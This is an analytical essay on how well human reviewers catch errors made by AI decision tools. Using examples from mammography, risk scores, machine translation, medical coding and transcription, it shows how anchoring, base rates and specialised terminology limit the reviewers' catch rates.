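Suppose the software misreads 5 percent of mammograms and a radiologist working alone misreads 10 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both will misread the same five mammograms in 1,000, on average (10 percent of 5 percent). A vendor who promised only five errors in 1,000 would be assuming that the errors are unrelated and that the correct reading prevails whenever the two disagree.

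Their errors are probably related, because dense tissue can hide a tumour from both. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 mammograms are hard. The software misreads 41 of the hard ones and 9 of the 900 easy ones, for a total of 50. The radiologist alone misreads 55 percent of the hard ones and 5 percent of the easy ones, for a total of 100. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both misread the same 23 or so mammograms, rather than 5. If she judged every image as she would alone, she could catch at most 54 percent of the software's errors, despite being right 90 percent of the time overall.

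An operator who has seen the AI's suggestion won't judge every image as she would alone. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant. The score anchors the judge, who becomes more likely to notice whatever fits it and so to reach the same conclusion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes a related effect, in which seeing the AI's recommendation changes how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient.

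Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models this influence for safety engineers who review an AI-written list of the ways a machine could hurt someone. The list shapes what they think of as a hazard. Siddique estimates that they spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort checking what is on it instead of looking for what is missing. When they find something new, they doubt themselves because the AI didn't mention it. Managers who have watched the AI finish in minutes also give them less time. Siddique multiplies these effects together, so three losses of 20 percent each would leave the engineers with about half their original ability to find hazards. Siddique assumed this multiplication rather than measuring it, and the losses might overlap in practice. Still, the model plausibly explains how a competent engineer could check the whole list and miss hazards that aren't on it.

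If the engineers instead write their own list before anyone compares it with the AI's, the AI's list can't influence them. But managers may still cut their time, and the engineers may still miss the same obscure hazard as the AI.

The residual-error formula avoids the shortcut's mistake only if *c* and *w* describe how the operator performs when she can see the tool's answer. Her accuracy when working without the tool is not enough to calculate them.

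### Catching errors as signal detection

The example above held the wrongful-override rate at 2 percent whatever the catch rate, but the two usually move together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, explain why with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a faint signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from noise.

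Each output looks more or less suspicious to the operator. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look odd. The operator's *sensitivity* is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her *response bias* is how much evidence she needs before she reports an error. Two radiologists with the same sensitivity might have very different catch rates if one reports errors on less evidence than the other.

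*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for sensitivity, *d′*. If the operator corrects every error she notices, it becomes:

**d′ = z(c) − z(w)**

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the operator who catches 60 percent and wrongly overrides 2 percent, *d′* is 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3. Keeping it at 2.3 and changing only her response bias gives these results for 1,000 cases:

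| Catch rate | Wrongful-override rate | Errors left if the tool makes 50 | Errors left if the tool makes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08% | 41 | 9 |
| 45% | 0.7% | 35 | 13 |
| 60% | 2% | 39 | 24 |
| 80% | 7% | 78 | 73 |

If an employer tells the operator to be more suspicious and her catch rate rises from 60 to 80 percent, the 5 percent tool's decisions contain twice as many errors after her review. She would do better to catch only about 45 percent of the tool's errors. With the 1 percent tool, review helps slightly if she intervenes so rarely that she misses 80 percent of errors, but preventing one wrong decision in 1,000 might not justify her salary.

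These rankings also depend on counting all errors equally. If an uncaught error did ten times as much harm as a wrongful override, the operator who catches 80 percent of errors would be the best of the four when using the 5 percent tool.

Raising her sensitivity would help more than changing her bias. If clearer images raised *d′* from 2.3 to 3.3, she could catch about 89 percent of the errors while still overriding only 2 percent of correct outputs. The 50 errors would then fall to about 24.

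*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* concludes that a test of reviewers should include true but surprising statements and penalise people for changing them, because a test that scores only the errors they catch rewards suspicion. How readily a person should accept the AI's advice also depends on how accurate they are compared with it. In the model of *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person about as accurate as the AI does best with no general leaning towards accepting or rejecting its advice, while someone less accurate gains by accepting more of it.

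Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, where there may be no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses their example of hiring software whose provider has set a standard that no group's selection rate should fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software invites three women and four men to interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the software has failed the standard, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The reviewer or her supervisor often has to decide whether this is an unfair output or an accident of small numbers. Until someone settles the standard, her catch rate has no definite value. A recruiter who sees one CV at a time may also be unable to notice the unfairness, because it only appears across the group.

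### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none, and neither does a workplace that ignores what she enters.
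- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including that a risk exists and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can choose a course of action and follow it through. Someone may lack it because she is exhausted, or because watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist reviewer who overwrites the high rankings that a university admissions tool gives to people of colour.

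Noticing errors is part of epistemic access, because an overseer who doesn't know that an output is wrong doesn't know enough about her situation. So nobody can certify in advance that an overseer will have epistemic access in every case; a radiologist who has it in the morning, for example, may lack it by evening.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the definition. Competence makes an overseer more likely to meet the four conditions, and an overseer without it is unlikely to be effective, but a competent person can still fail to meet the conditions.

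The definition relies heavily on vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting." Sterz and colleagues regard the vagueness as necessary because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. Their reason is fair, but the vagueness means a deployer can't use the definition to find out whether its own reviewers are good enough.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the knowledge condition into three questions: whether the relevant information is available to the overseer, whether she detects it, and whether she interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether she can act and whether a workable action exists. In the asylum example, a caseworker who sees only the summary lacks the relevant information, so training her to read summaries more carefully wouldn't help.

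### Green's objection that oversight makes bad tools acceptable

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. According to Green, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight that the policies call for. Green argues that the policies therefore give agencies "a false sense of security" and help them adopt tools that they shouldn't use at all.

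The formula can quantify the second flaw. Suppose an agency would never let a tool with a 10 percent error rate make decisions alone, but accepts it because a caseworker will review every output. If she catches 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overrides 2 percent of the correct outputs, 58 errors remain in 1,000 cases. A tool with a 5 percent error rate would have made 50 with no review. The caseworker reduces the errors from 100 to 58, but the public is still worse off if the agency didn't look for a better tool because it had her.

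Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing, so there would be no reason to use it.

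Green also criticises the idea that oversight is meaningful only if people regularly disagree with the tool. Official guidance in the EU and UK has warned that a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the tool too often. The arithmetic supports Green's criticism. When a tool is wrong once in 100 cases, a perfect reviewer disagrees with it once. If her employer expected five disagreements, at least four would have to be wrongful overrides.

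One reply is that oversight can be unreliable and still useful. An operator who misses 40 percent of errors is unreliable by any ordinary standard, but she still reduces 50 errors to 39. Green's evidence therefore counts much more against treating review as a guarantee than against having review at all.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the research is mixed, since operators do sometimes catch automated systems' errors, and better design can help them. They point to tools that propose a set of answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen probability. A person picks from the set unless it has only one answer, in which case that answer stands. On some tasks, people restricted to the set were more accurate than people who could choose freely. This is encouraging, although the method improves accuracy by limiting the operator's power to overrule the tool.

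Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that oversight can create a false sense of security if overseers fail systematically, but notes that no general assessment of their reliability is available. Some people defer too much to algorithms, while others reject them even when the algorithms are more accurate. Either tendency could dominate in a particular office.

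Green also opposes leaving decisions to algorithms alone. Instead, Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify in writing why it suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. A caseworker could still review every output, but the agency would have to show that she catches errors before relying on her. The formula supports this requirement because *c* and *w* are measurable, and an agency that hasn't measured them doesn't know whether its safeguard reduces errors.

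### The European Data Protection Supervisor's twelve assumptions

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed or unsafe, and illustrates each with a case.

| Assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky (2016) |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
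| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Wrong suggestions lowered radiologists' accuracy on mammograms |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's reoffending scores |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm that set English exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override its automatic stabiliser control |
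| Operators have the means to override | Some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or banned overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse antidepressant treatments |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in a domestic-violence risk score |
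| Operators are able to do the task | A safety driver was watching television when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian (2018) |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Targets at Australia's welfare agency rewarded staff for issuing many debt notices, not accurate ones |

The list is strong evidence that every premise about the operator can fail. A hospital can't use it to estimate how likely its own radiologists are to fail, because the EDPS chose the cases to illustrate failures. Several also involve people controlling vehicles in real time, who had only seconds to react and no time to study a recommendation.

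The EDPS treats oversight as one of several complementary protections and recommends giving operators enough time, decent working conditions and freedom from reprisals. Gaube and colleagues go further and divide oversight into layers. A radiologist corrects individual reports, while other staff look for patterns across thousands of them and can suspend the tool. This would help with errors that are invisible in a single case, but it also gives the people in each layer a reason to assume that someone in another layer is watching.

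### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

Human review may be worth having even where it adds errors, because someone may need to explain the decision and answer for it, and the person it affects may have a claim to a human judgement of her circumstances.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green cites the argument that treating an individual justly requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, because an algorithm can't adapt its rules to a case its designers didn't foresee. A claimant could reasonably want an official to hear her explanation even if the official is slightly less accurate than the software.

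With the 1 percent tool, the formula gives about 14 extra errors per 1,000 cases when a human makes the decision. A legislature might accept those errors to have a human decide asylum claims and not accept them for parking permits, but it should know about them when it chooses.

This justification still requires the operator to examine the case and have authority over the decision. An official who approves whatever appears on the screen gives the claimant no human judgement. She may leave the claimant worse off than full automation would because, as Computer Weekly points out, decisions with some human input don't attract the legal protections that apply to solely automated ones. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence.

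### Liability and the moral crumple zone

Having a reviewer also gives people someone to blame when the system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Chiodo and colleagues add that blaming the operator can keep a faulty system in use.

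Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after police facial recognition software produced a false match. The companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The investigators may well have deserved criticism, but they hadn't chosen the software, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96 percent of the time.

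Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which suggests a limit to such blame. A doctor who had no way of knowing that a tool had malfunctioned would not be morally responsible for missing the malfunction, even if a contract said she was. But a doctor who never opened the scan also lacked knowledge, and most people would blame her. It therefore seems better to define epistemic access by what she could reasonably have found out.

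*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an experiment with physicians, suggests that physicians may find malfunctions hard to detect, and that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability. Both can monitor a tool across many patients, while a doctor under time pressure sees one at a time.

Who is legally liable for errors also affects how well review works. A hospital that pays for the errors its radiologists miss has a reason to measure their catch rate and give them more time. If the radiologist bears the cost alone, the hospital has less reason to do either. The threat of blame may make her more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can also discourage overrides. If she must file a report for each override and expects trouble justifying it, she may accept a 2 that she doubts.

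## What an operator must know to read specialised terms, codes and scores

A radiologist with plenty of time and no fear of blame can still correct only the errors she recognises. To recognise them, she may need to know four different things:

- what a term means in her profession
- what the tool's maker means by it
- what a number or threshold implies about the case
- what the source material contained before the tool processed it.

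An operator's licence is good evidence that she knows the professional meaning of a term, code or score. It is weaker evidence that she can reason about probabilities, and no evidence that she knows how a vendor set a threshold or that she has looked at the source. When a company calls its operators qualified to read the output, it usually seems to mean only that they know the professional meaning.

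### What BI-RADS 3 and 4 mean

The numbers on the BI-RADS scale look like equal steps, but they are not. The American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains the scale, and ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives these meanings:

| Category | Assessment | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not given | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |
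| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up, typically in six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Above 2%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not applicable | Treatment |

At least 98 in 100 women with a 3 should turn out not to have cancer, though a layperson might take the score for a middling result. Once the chance of cancer passes 2 percent, the score becomes a 4 and the advice changes from waiting to a biopsy. Category 4 covers almost the whole remaining range, so radiologists can divide it into 4A (up to 10 percent), 4B (up to 50 percent) and 4C (above 50 percent). If software displays only a 4, a doctor can't tell from the score whether a woman probably has cancer (4C) or probably doesn't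 (4A).

A radiologist also knows when each category applies, which someone who had only memorised the table wouldn't know. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* explains that a 3 doesn't belong on a screening mammogram, because radiologists assign it only after a full diagnostic work-up. If software suggests a 3 for a screening image, she can tell that something is wrong before she looks at the image.

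Even professional terms change. The ACR's 2025 edition of BI-RADS was the first in twelve years, and *BI-RADS v2025* (2025) lists the terms that were replaced. For instance, "milk of calcium" is now "layering". Some of the changes can affect the category a radiologist assigns. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* describes a 50-year-old woman with a 12-millimetre mass that has a wavy outline. Under the 2013 edition, a radiologist would have called the margin "microlobulated", a suspicious term, and most likely assigned category 4A. The new edition drops that term, so a radiologist would now call the shape "lobulated", which is only slightly more suspicious than oval, and weigh other features before choosing a category. Software trained on reports from before the change could disagree with the radiologist about this woman because the software learned the older edition's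 terms.

Radiologists also disagree with each other. An early study of the new vocabulary measured readers' agreement about one type of finding on contrast-enhanced mammograms at 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A mismatch between the software and one radiologist is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong. The official percentages are also approximate. In one large series cited by the same review, 34 percent of category 4 findings and 81 percent of category 5 findings were cancer. The review takes this as support for the official ranges, but 81 percent is well below the 95 percent that defines category 5.

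### What a tool's maker means by "high risk"

A judge who knows the legal standard can still misread a risk label. Many US states allow the indefinite detention of people who are "likely" to commit another sexual offence. *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend* reports that some of these states define "likely" as more likely than not, which implies a chance above 50 percent, while others leave it undefined. A judge in a state with the 50 percent test might assume that a person whom a tool labels "high risk" meets it, but the tool's designers may have set the cutoff for that label at a different level of risk.

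The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, flags some defendants for new violent crime. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, reports that between 8.6 and 11 percent of the people flagged were re-arrested for a violent charge within six months of release. The flag could still be useful if unflagged people are re-arrested much less often, but a judge who hears "flagged for violence" may well imagine a figure far above 11 percent. In The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, reform advocates in Chicago suspect that judges treat "high risk" defendants more harshly because they overestimate the threat, though this explanation is not based on a measurement of what the judges believed.

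The same article describes another PSA scale, for new crime of any kind. In the data behind the tool, 55 percent of people with the highest score on this scale were re-arrested, compared with about one in ten people flagged on the other scale. The designers used data from places other than Cook County, which includes Chicago, so neither figure necessarily holds there.

Labels in forensic psychiatry have the same problem. *Integrating static and modifiable risk factors in violence risk assessment* compared clinicians' judgements with FoVOx, a tool that estimates the chance that a discharged patient will commit a violent crime within two years. Its estimates for 95 patients ranged from 0 to 40 percent, so even the seven patients it rated high-risk were, by its estimates, more likely than not to commit no violent crime in that time. The median estimate was 7 percent, and since the tool rated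 only 30 percent of patients low-risk, 7 percent must have counted as medium. Clinicians and FoVOx agreed on whether a patient was low-risk in 42 of 90 cases, barely better than chance. Part of this disagreement may be about what "low-risk" means, since a clinician who thought 7 percent was a low risk would reject the tool's label while accepting its estimate.

Risk labels sometimes refer to different outcomes rather than different amounts of the same risk. The EDPS describes a tool used by police in Durham that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk. "High risk" was a forecast that the person would commit a serious offence within two years, and "moderate risk" was a forecast of a less serious one. A custody officer who read "moderate" as "might or might not reoffend" would have misunderstood it, even if he had dealt with many suspects.

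One remedy is to tie the words to stated rates. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* sets out five levels proposed by the Council of State Governments' Justice Center in the US. People in Level I have a less than 5 percent chance of reoffending over two years, and those in Level III, the typical cases, have a 30 to 49 percent chance. FoVOx covers only violent crimes, which are rarer than crimes of all kinds, so it isn't fair to equate a patient at the top of its range, with 40 percent, with a typical case in Level III. A judge needs to know the rate, the period and what the tool's maker counted as reoffending.

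An operator can't work out what a tool's terms, codes and scores mean from legal or medical training alone, and has to get this information from the maker. The FDA's demand that doctors understand a tool's inputs helps in part, but a doctor can understand every input and still not know where the maker set the cutoff for "high".

### The Basque EPV-R score

In the Basque Country, police officers assess reports of partner violence with a 20-question form called the EPV-R, and judges see the result when they decide whether to order a man to stay away from his partner. Some judges have an hour to decide. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, citing a chief inspector, reports that the maximum score is 48 points and that a score above 10 is rated medium, above 18 high and above 24 severe.

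Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2022), in *Judging the algorithm*, identified several things that a judge would need to know in order to read the result:

- "Low risk" is relative. Psychologists developed the form from the cases of 1,081 men whose partners had reported them to the police, so a low score means low for a man in that group. A judge could easily take it to mean that there is hardly any danger.
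- The form may be incomplete. Officers must ask at least 12 of the 20 questions, AlgorithmWatch reports, and the revised version fills the gaps with averages. The judge gets no sign of how many answers are real.
- Many answers are opinions. Officers decide, for example, whether a man is very intensely jealous. In the development data they had answered yes for 77 percent of the men who had committed severe violence and for 56 percent of the others.

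The scale has also changed. The developers treated 10 as high risk on the original version, which had a maximum of 20. On the current scale, a 12 is only just medium risk. A judge who looked up the developers' 2009 article could therefore mistake a 12 for high risk.

The EDPS's statement that judges and police officers often lacked training in reading the score rests on thin evidence. Valdivia and colleagues relied on one judge's account, that of Julián García Marcos, who is one of the three authors, and they didn't study how the police use the form. He recalled that nobody had told him how the tool worked and that he had repeatedly tried and failed to find out what a score was based on. His account shows that an experienced judge can receive these scores without an explanation, but not how many others did.

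García Marcos caught what he believed was an error. A man was stalking his former partner. He watched her home from a bench and rang the bell at night, and she and her daughter both needed mental health treatment as a result. The EPV-R result was low, probably because the form weights weapons and physical violence heavily and the man had used neither. The judge considered the risk high and granted a protection order. He could do this without understanding the scoring because he knew the facts of the case. But he pointed out that a defence lawyer can use a low rating to argue against an order, and a judge who doesn't know what the rating is based on will struggle to answer.

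The EPV-R's error rate is disputed. Valdivia and colleagues took the developers' published results for a cut-off of 10 and found that the tool flagged 280 men, 129 of whom were in the severe group. It missed 140 of the 269 men in that group, or 52 percent. Its accuracy was 73 percent, lower than the 75 percent that would come from calling every man non-severe.

*Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country* (2025), a reply to their paper, objects that these figures come from a pilot version and not from the system in use since May 2013, which has different weights and cut-offs. It also criticises them for generalising from one professional. Both objections seem right, and the 52 percent figure shouldn't be used to judge the current tool. But the first objection also shows that a judge has to know which version of a tool a published error rate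 describes before she can use it. Like the paper it criticises, the reply suggests better risk reports and training for judicial professionals.

Police officers may raise the level that the EPV-R gives but may not lower it. The chief inspector told AlgorithmWatch that they normally raise it, but the force doesn't record how often. A count of these cases, in which officers thought the score was too low, would be a useful start in finding out where the form fails.

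### Why a positive result can be wrong 85 percent of the time

Suppose software screens for a disease that 1 percent of patients have. Its *sensitivity* is 90 percent, meaning it flags 90 percent of the people who have the disease. Its *specificity* is 95 percent, meaning it clears 95 percent of those who don't. If it flags a patient, how likely is she to have the disease?

Take 10,000 patients. Of the 100 who are ill, the software flags 90. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, it wrongly flags 5 percent, or 495. That makes 585 flags, of which 90 are right, so the answer is about 15 percent. Written as a formula, with the prevalence being the share of patients who have the disease:

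**chance that a positive is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]**

The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are 99 healthy patients for every ill one, so even a small percentage of the healthy patients can be more people than a large percentage of the ill ones.

This determines how often an operator should expect to disagree with the software. A doctor who reviews these flags should reject about 85 in 100. If she believes that a flag is 90 percent likely to be right, she will probably attribute her doubts to inexperience and accept many flags that she should reject. Only 10 of the software's 9,415 negative results are wrong, so she would have to examine over 900 cleared patients to find each error.

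The figure also depends on where the hospital uses the software. In a specialist clinic where 25 percent of patients have the disease, the same software would flag 2,250 ill patients and 375 healthy ones out of 10,000, so 86 percent of its flags would be correct. A doctor who learned to trust its flags there would trust them far too much in a screening programme.

For decades, doctors have done poorly when researchers asked them what a positive test result means. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely a person with a positive result is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Eleven gave the correct answer, about 2 percent, and the most common answer was 95 percent. When Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in Boston in 2014, 14 of 61 got it right, and the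 most common answer was again 95 percent.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies how people understand risk, asked 160 German gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. He gave them a prevalence of 1 percent, a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 9 percent. With these figures, about one positive result in ten is correct. Only 21 percent of the gynaecologists chose the right answer from four options, slightly fewer than if they had all guessed, and most chose 81 or 90 percent. They explain mammogram results to patients and certainly knew what a positive mammogram was, but most greatly overestimated how often one is correct.

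Doctors may be better at interpreting test results than their answers to written puzzles suggest. The Harvard question left out the test's sensitivity, and a radiologist who has recalled hundreds of women knows from experience that most of them turn out to be healthy, even if she cannot calculate the probability. But she does not yet have that experience with a new tool. She starts with the vendor's figures, usually sensitivity and specificity, which are the same measures that the gynaecologists misinterpreted.

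A percentage beside an individual suggestion can be even harder to interpret. An operator who sees "92%" next to a diagnosis can't tell from the number alone whether the vendor has verified that diagnoses with that score are right 92 times in 100, or whether it is an internal score that has never been compared with results.

### Machine translation and the "qualified human translator"

When a tool produces text instead of a score, the whole output may be specialised terminology. US health-care rules address this more directly than the rules on AI reviewers do. The federal regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, 45 CFR 92.201) requires a hospital that receives federal money to have a "qualified human translator" review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential,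 or when the original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". Discharge instructions would normally meet all three conditions.

The rule was still in the regulations in July 2026. A federal court had struck down only the gender identity parts of the wider 2024 rule in October 2025. In June 2026, HHS, the US health department, announced that it would continue enforcing the protections against discrimination by national origin, which include language access.

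A qualified translator needs more than the ability to speak both languages. eCFR's *Definitions* requires demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both written languages. The translator must be able to translate accurately and impartially, using any necessary specialised vocabulary, "without changes, omissions, or additions", while preserving the tone and emotional level of the original. Translators must also follow their profession's ethical principles, including confidentiality. The regulations have a separate category for bilingual staff, who must show that they can speak and understand both languages, including the terminology. A bilingual nurse could therefore be qualified to explain a diagnosis to a patient in Spanish but not to review the Spanish leaflet. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* quotes a similar HHS warning about interpreters, that someone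 who speaks both languages "may not be qualified".

This is one of the few rules for reviewers that mention specialised vocabulary. Its weakness is that it describes a person who translates well, and reviewing is a different task. A translator has to read every sentence of the original, but a reviewer with a finished draft can approve it because it makes sense in the target language, without checking the original. The words "without changes, omissions, or additions" suggest that she ought to compare the two texts, since she can't notice an omission otherwise, but the regulation doesn't specify how to review. It also sets no examination, so in practice the hospital decides whether she has demonstrated enough.

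When HHS proposed requiring a person to review machine translations, it reported that all the studies it had examined found error rates too high for the translations to be used unedited, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Translation software has improved a great deal since then. Even in 2019, when Khoong and colleagues ran 100 sets of emergency-department instructions through Google Translate, 92 percent of the Spanish sentences and 81 percent of the Chinese ones were accurate. About 2 percent of the Spanish sentences and 8 percent of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. At the Spanish rate, a reviewer would read about 50 sentences, most of them accurate, for each one that could cause significant harm.

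A dangerous mistranslation can look normal. In American hospitals, "hold your warfarin until Friday" means that the patient should stop taking warfarin, a blood thinner, until then. Suppose the software translates this as *mantenga su warfarina hasta el viernes*, which means that the patient should keep taking it until Friday. The Spanish is grammatical and the instruction is plausible, so a reviewer who reads only the Spanish has no reason to question it. To catch the error, a reviewer must compare the Spanish with the English and know what doctors mean by "hold". A reviewer who makes the comparison without knowing this may still accept the translation, because "keep" is one of the ordinary meanings of "hold".

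Legal English poses the same problem. In a contract, "consideration" is what each side gives in return for the other's promise. Translating it into French as *considération* is a mistake, because that word, though correctly spelled, means something closer to esteem.

### Why a fluent wrong term is hard to spot

People who check text rely on signs of error, such as broken grammar or a word that doesn't fit. Older translation software produced many of these signs, often in the same sentences as errors of meaning. Newer systems write smoothly whether or not the meaning is right. Wrong outputs therefore no longer look much more suspicious than correct ones, so the reviewer's ability to tell them apart, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity, falls even though she knows as much as before.

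In 2019, the translation researcher Masaru Yamada compared two groups of Japanese students who corrected machine translations. One group worked on output from an older statistical system, the other on output from Google's newer neural system. The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural output, and Yamada's explanation was that these errors resembled those a human would make. Professionals would presumably do better than students. But machine translations were clumsier in 2019 than they are today, so professionals now face errors that are harder to see than the ones the students missed.

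A better tool can therefore also lower the catch rate. If a vendor removes the clumsy errors and leaves the fluent ones, the reviewer will correct a smaller share of the remaining errors, even though the total number of errors falls. An agency that judged its translators by catch rate alone would wrongly conclude that they had become careless.

### Codes for diagnoses and side effects

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which insurers use for payment and researchers for statistics. Drug companies and regulators record side effects with terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). AI tools can suggest an ICD code or MedDRA term from a doctor's notes or a patient's report, and a trained coder can accept it or choose another.

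A code reveals even less than a fluent sentence about whether it fits the patient. In the American version of ICD-10, E10.9 is type 1 diabetes without complications and E11.9 is type 2. A coder who knows both codes can't tell from "E10.9" alone that the patient has type 2. Codes for a broken wrist pose the same problem, because one digit distinguishes the right arm from the left. Even a coder who knows the terminology perfectly has to read the notes to learn whether the code is right for the patient.

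Language models have made both obvious and hidden errors of this kind. In 2024 Soroush and colleagues gave several models the official descriptions of billing codes and asked for the codes. GPT-4, the best model tested, gave exactly the right ICD-10 code about a third of the time. Some wrong answers were codes that don't exist, and others were real codes for something else. Today's models are far more capable, and a coding tool can look codes up instead of recalling them. That should eliminate nearly all the invented codes, which billing software would have rejected anyway, so the errors left for the coder to catch should be valid codes for the wrong condition.

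MedDRA adds a difficulty because many of its terms are close in meaning. Suppose a patient writes that two weeks after starting a drug she "felt like ending it all", and the tool suggests "Depressed mood". That is a valid term and partly describes her, but a safety team that later counts reports of "Suicidal ideation" will miss hers. The coder would catch the error if she read the patient's own words. If the screen showed only the suggested term and a summary such as "patient reported low mood", she would probably accept the term, however much MedDRA training she had.

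Even with the source, coders may disagree about whether "Depressed mood" is wrong or just imprecise, so someone has to decide first what counts as an error, as with the hiring software.

### Transcripts and the missing recording

A doctor who dictates a note can compare the text with what they said, and there is good evidence that this kind of review works. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues examined 217 dictated clinical documents. The raw output of the speech-recognition software had 7.4 errors per 100 words. Professional transcriptionists reduced this to 0.4, and the versions that doctors finally signed had 0.3. The transcriptionists removed about 95 percent of the errors, a far higher share than the cockpit students managed. They had an advantage because the software's errors were frequent enough to keep them alert and they could listen to the dictation. The doctors knew more medicine, but the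 text they read already looked clean.

Newer speech software makes fewer errors, but some of them are invented text rather than garbled words. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and found that about 1 percent of its transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The rate was higher for people with aphasia, a language disorder, who pause more. Later models may invent less. An invented sentence that suits the patient is harder to notice than a garbled drug name because nothing in the text looks wrong.

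Software that turns a conversation into a clinical note can make other kinds of error. A patient mentions that her mother had breast cancer, and the note records breast cancer in the patient's own history. She says that she stopped her tablets in March, and the note lists them as current. The doctor heard the conversation, so for an hour or two she can check the note against her memory. By the end of a clinic with 25 patients, she may not remember the conversation well enough to do this, and a colleague who reads the note next year will have no other record to check it against.

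The errors in this section differ in how much the operator can see without the source:

| Error | Visible in the output alone? | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| A code that doesn't exist | Yes | The list of codes |
| A BI-RADS 3 on a screening mammogram | Yes | Professional rules for using the scale |
| A dose ten times too high | Usually | Knowledge of normal doses |
| "Keep taking" instead of "stop taking" | Rarely | The original text and the clinical meaning of "hold" |
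| A "low" risk score based on 12 answers out of 20 | No | The completed form and the maker's scoring rules |
| The code for the wrong arm | No | The notes or the X-ray |
| An allergy missing from a summary | No | The full record |
| An invented sentence that fits the case | No | The recording |

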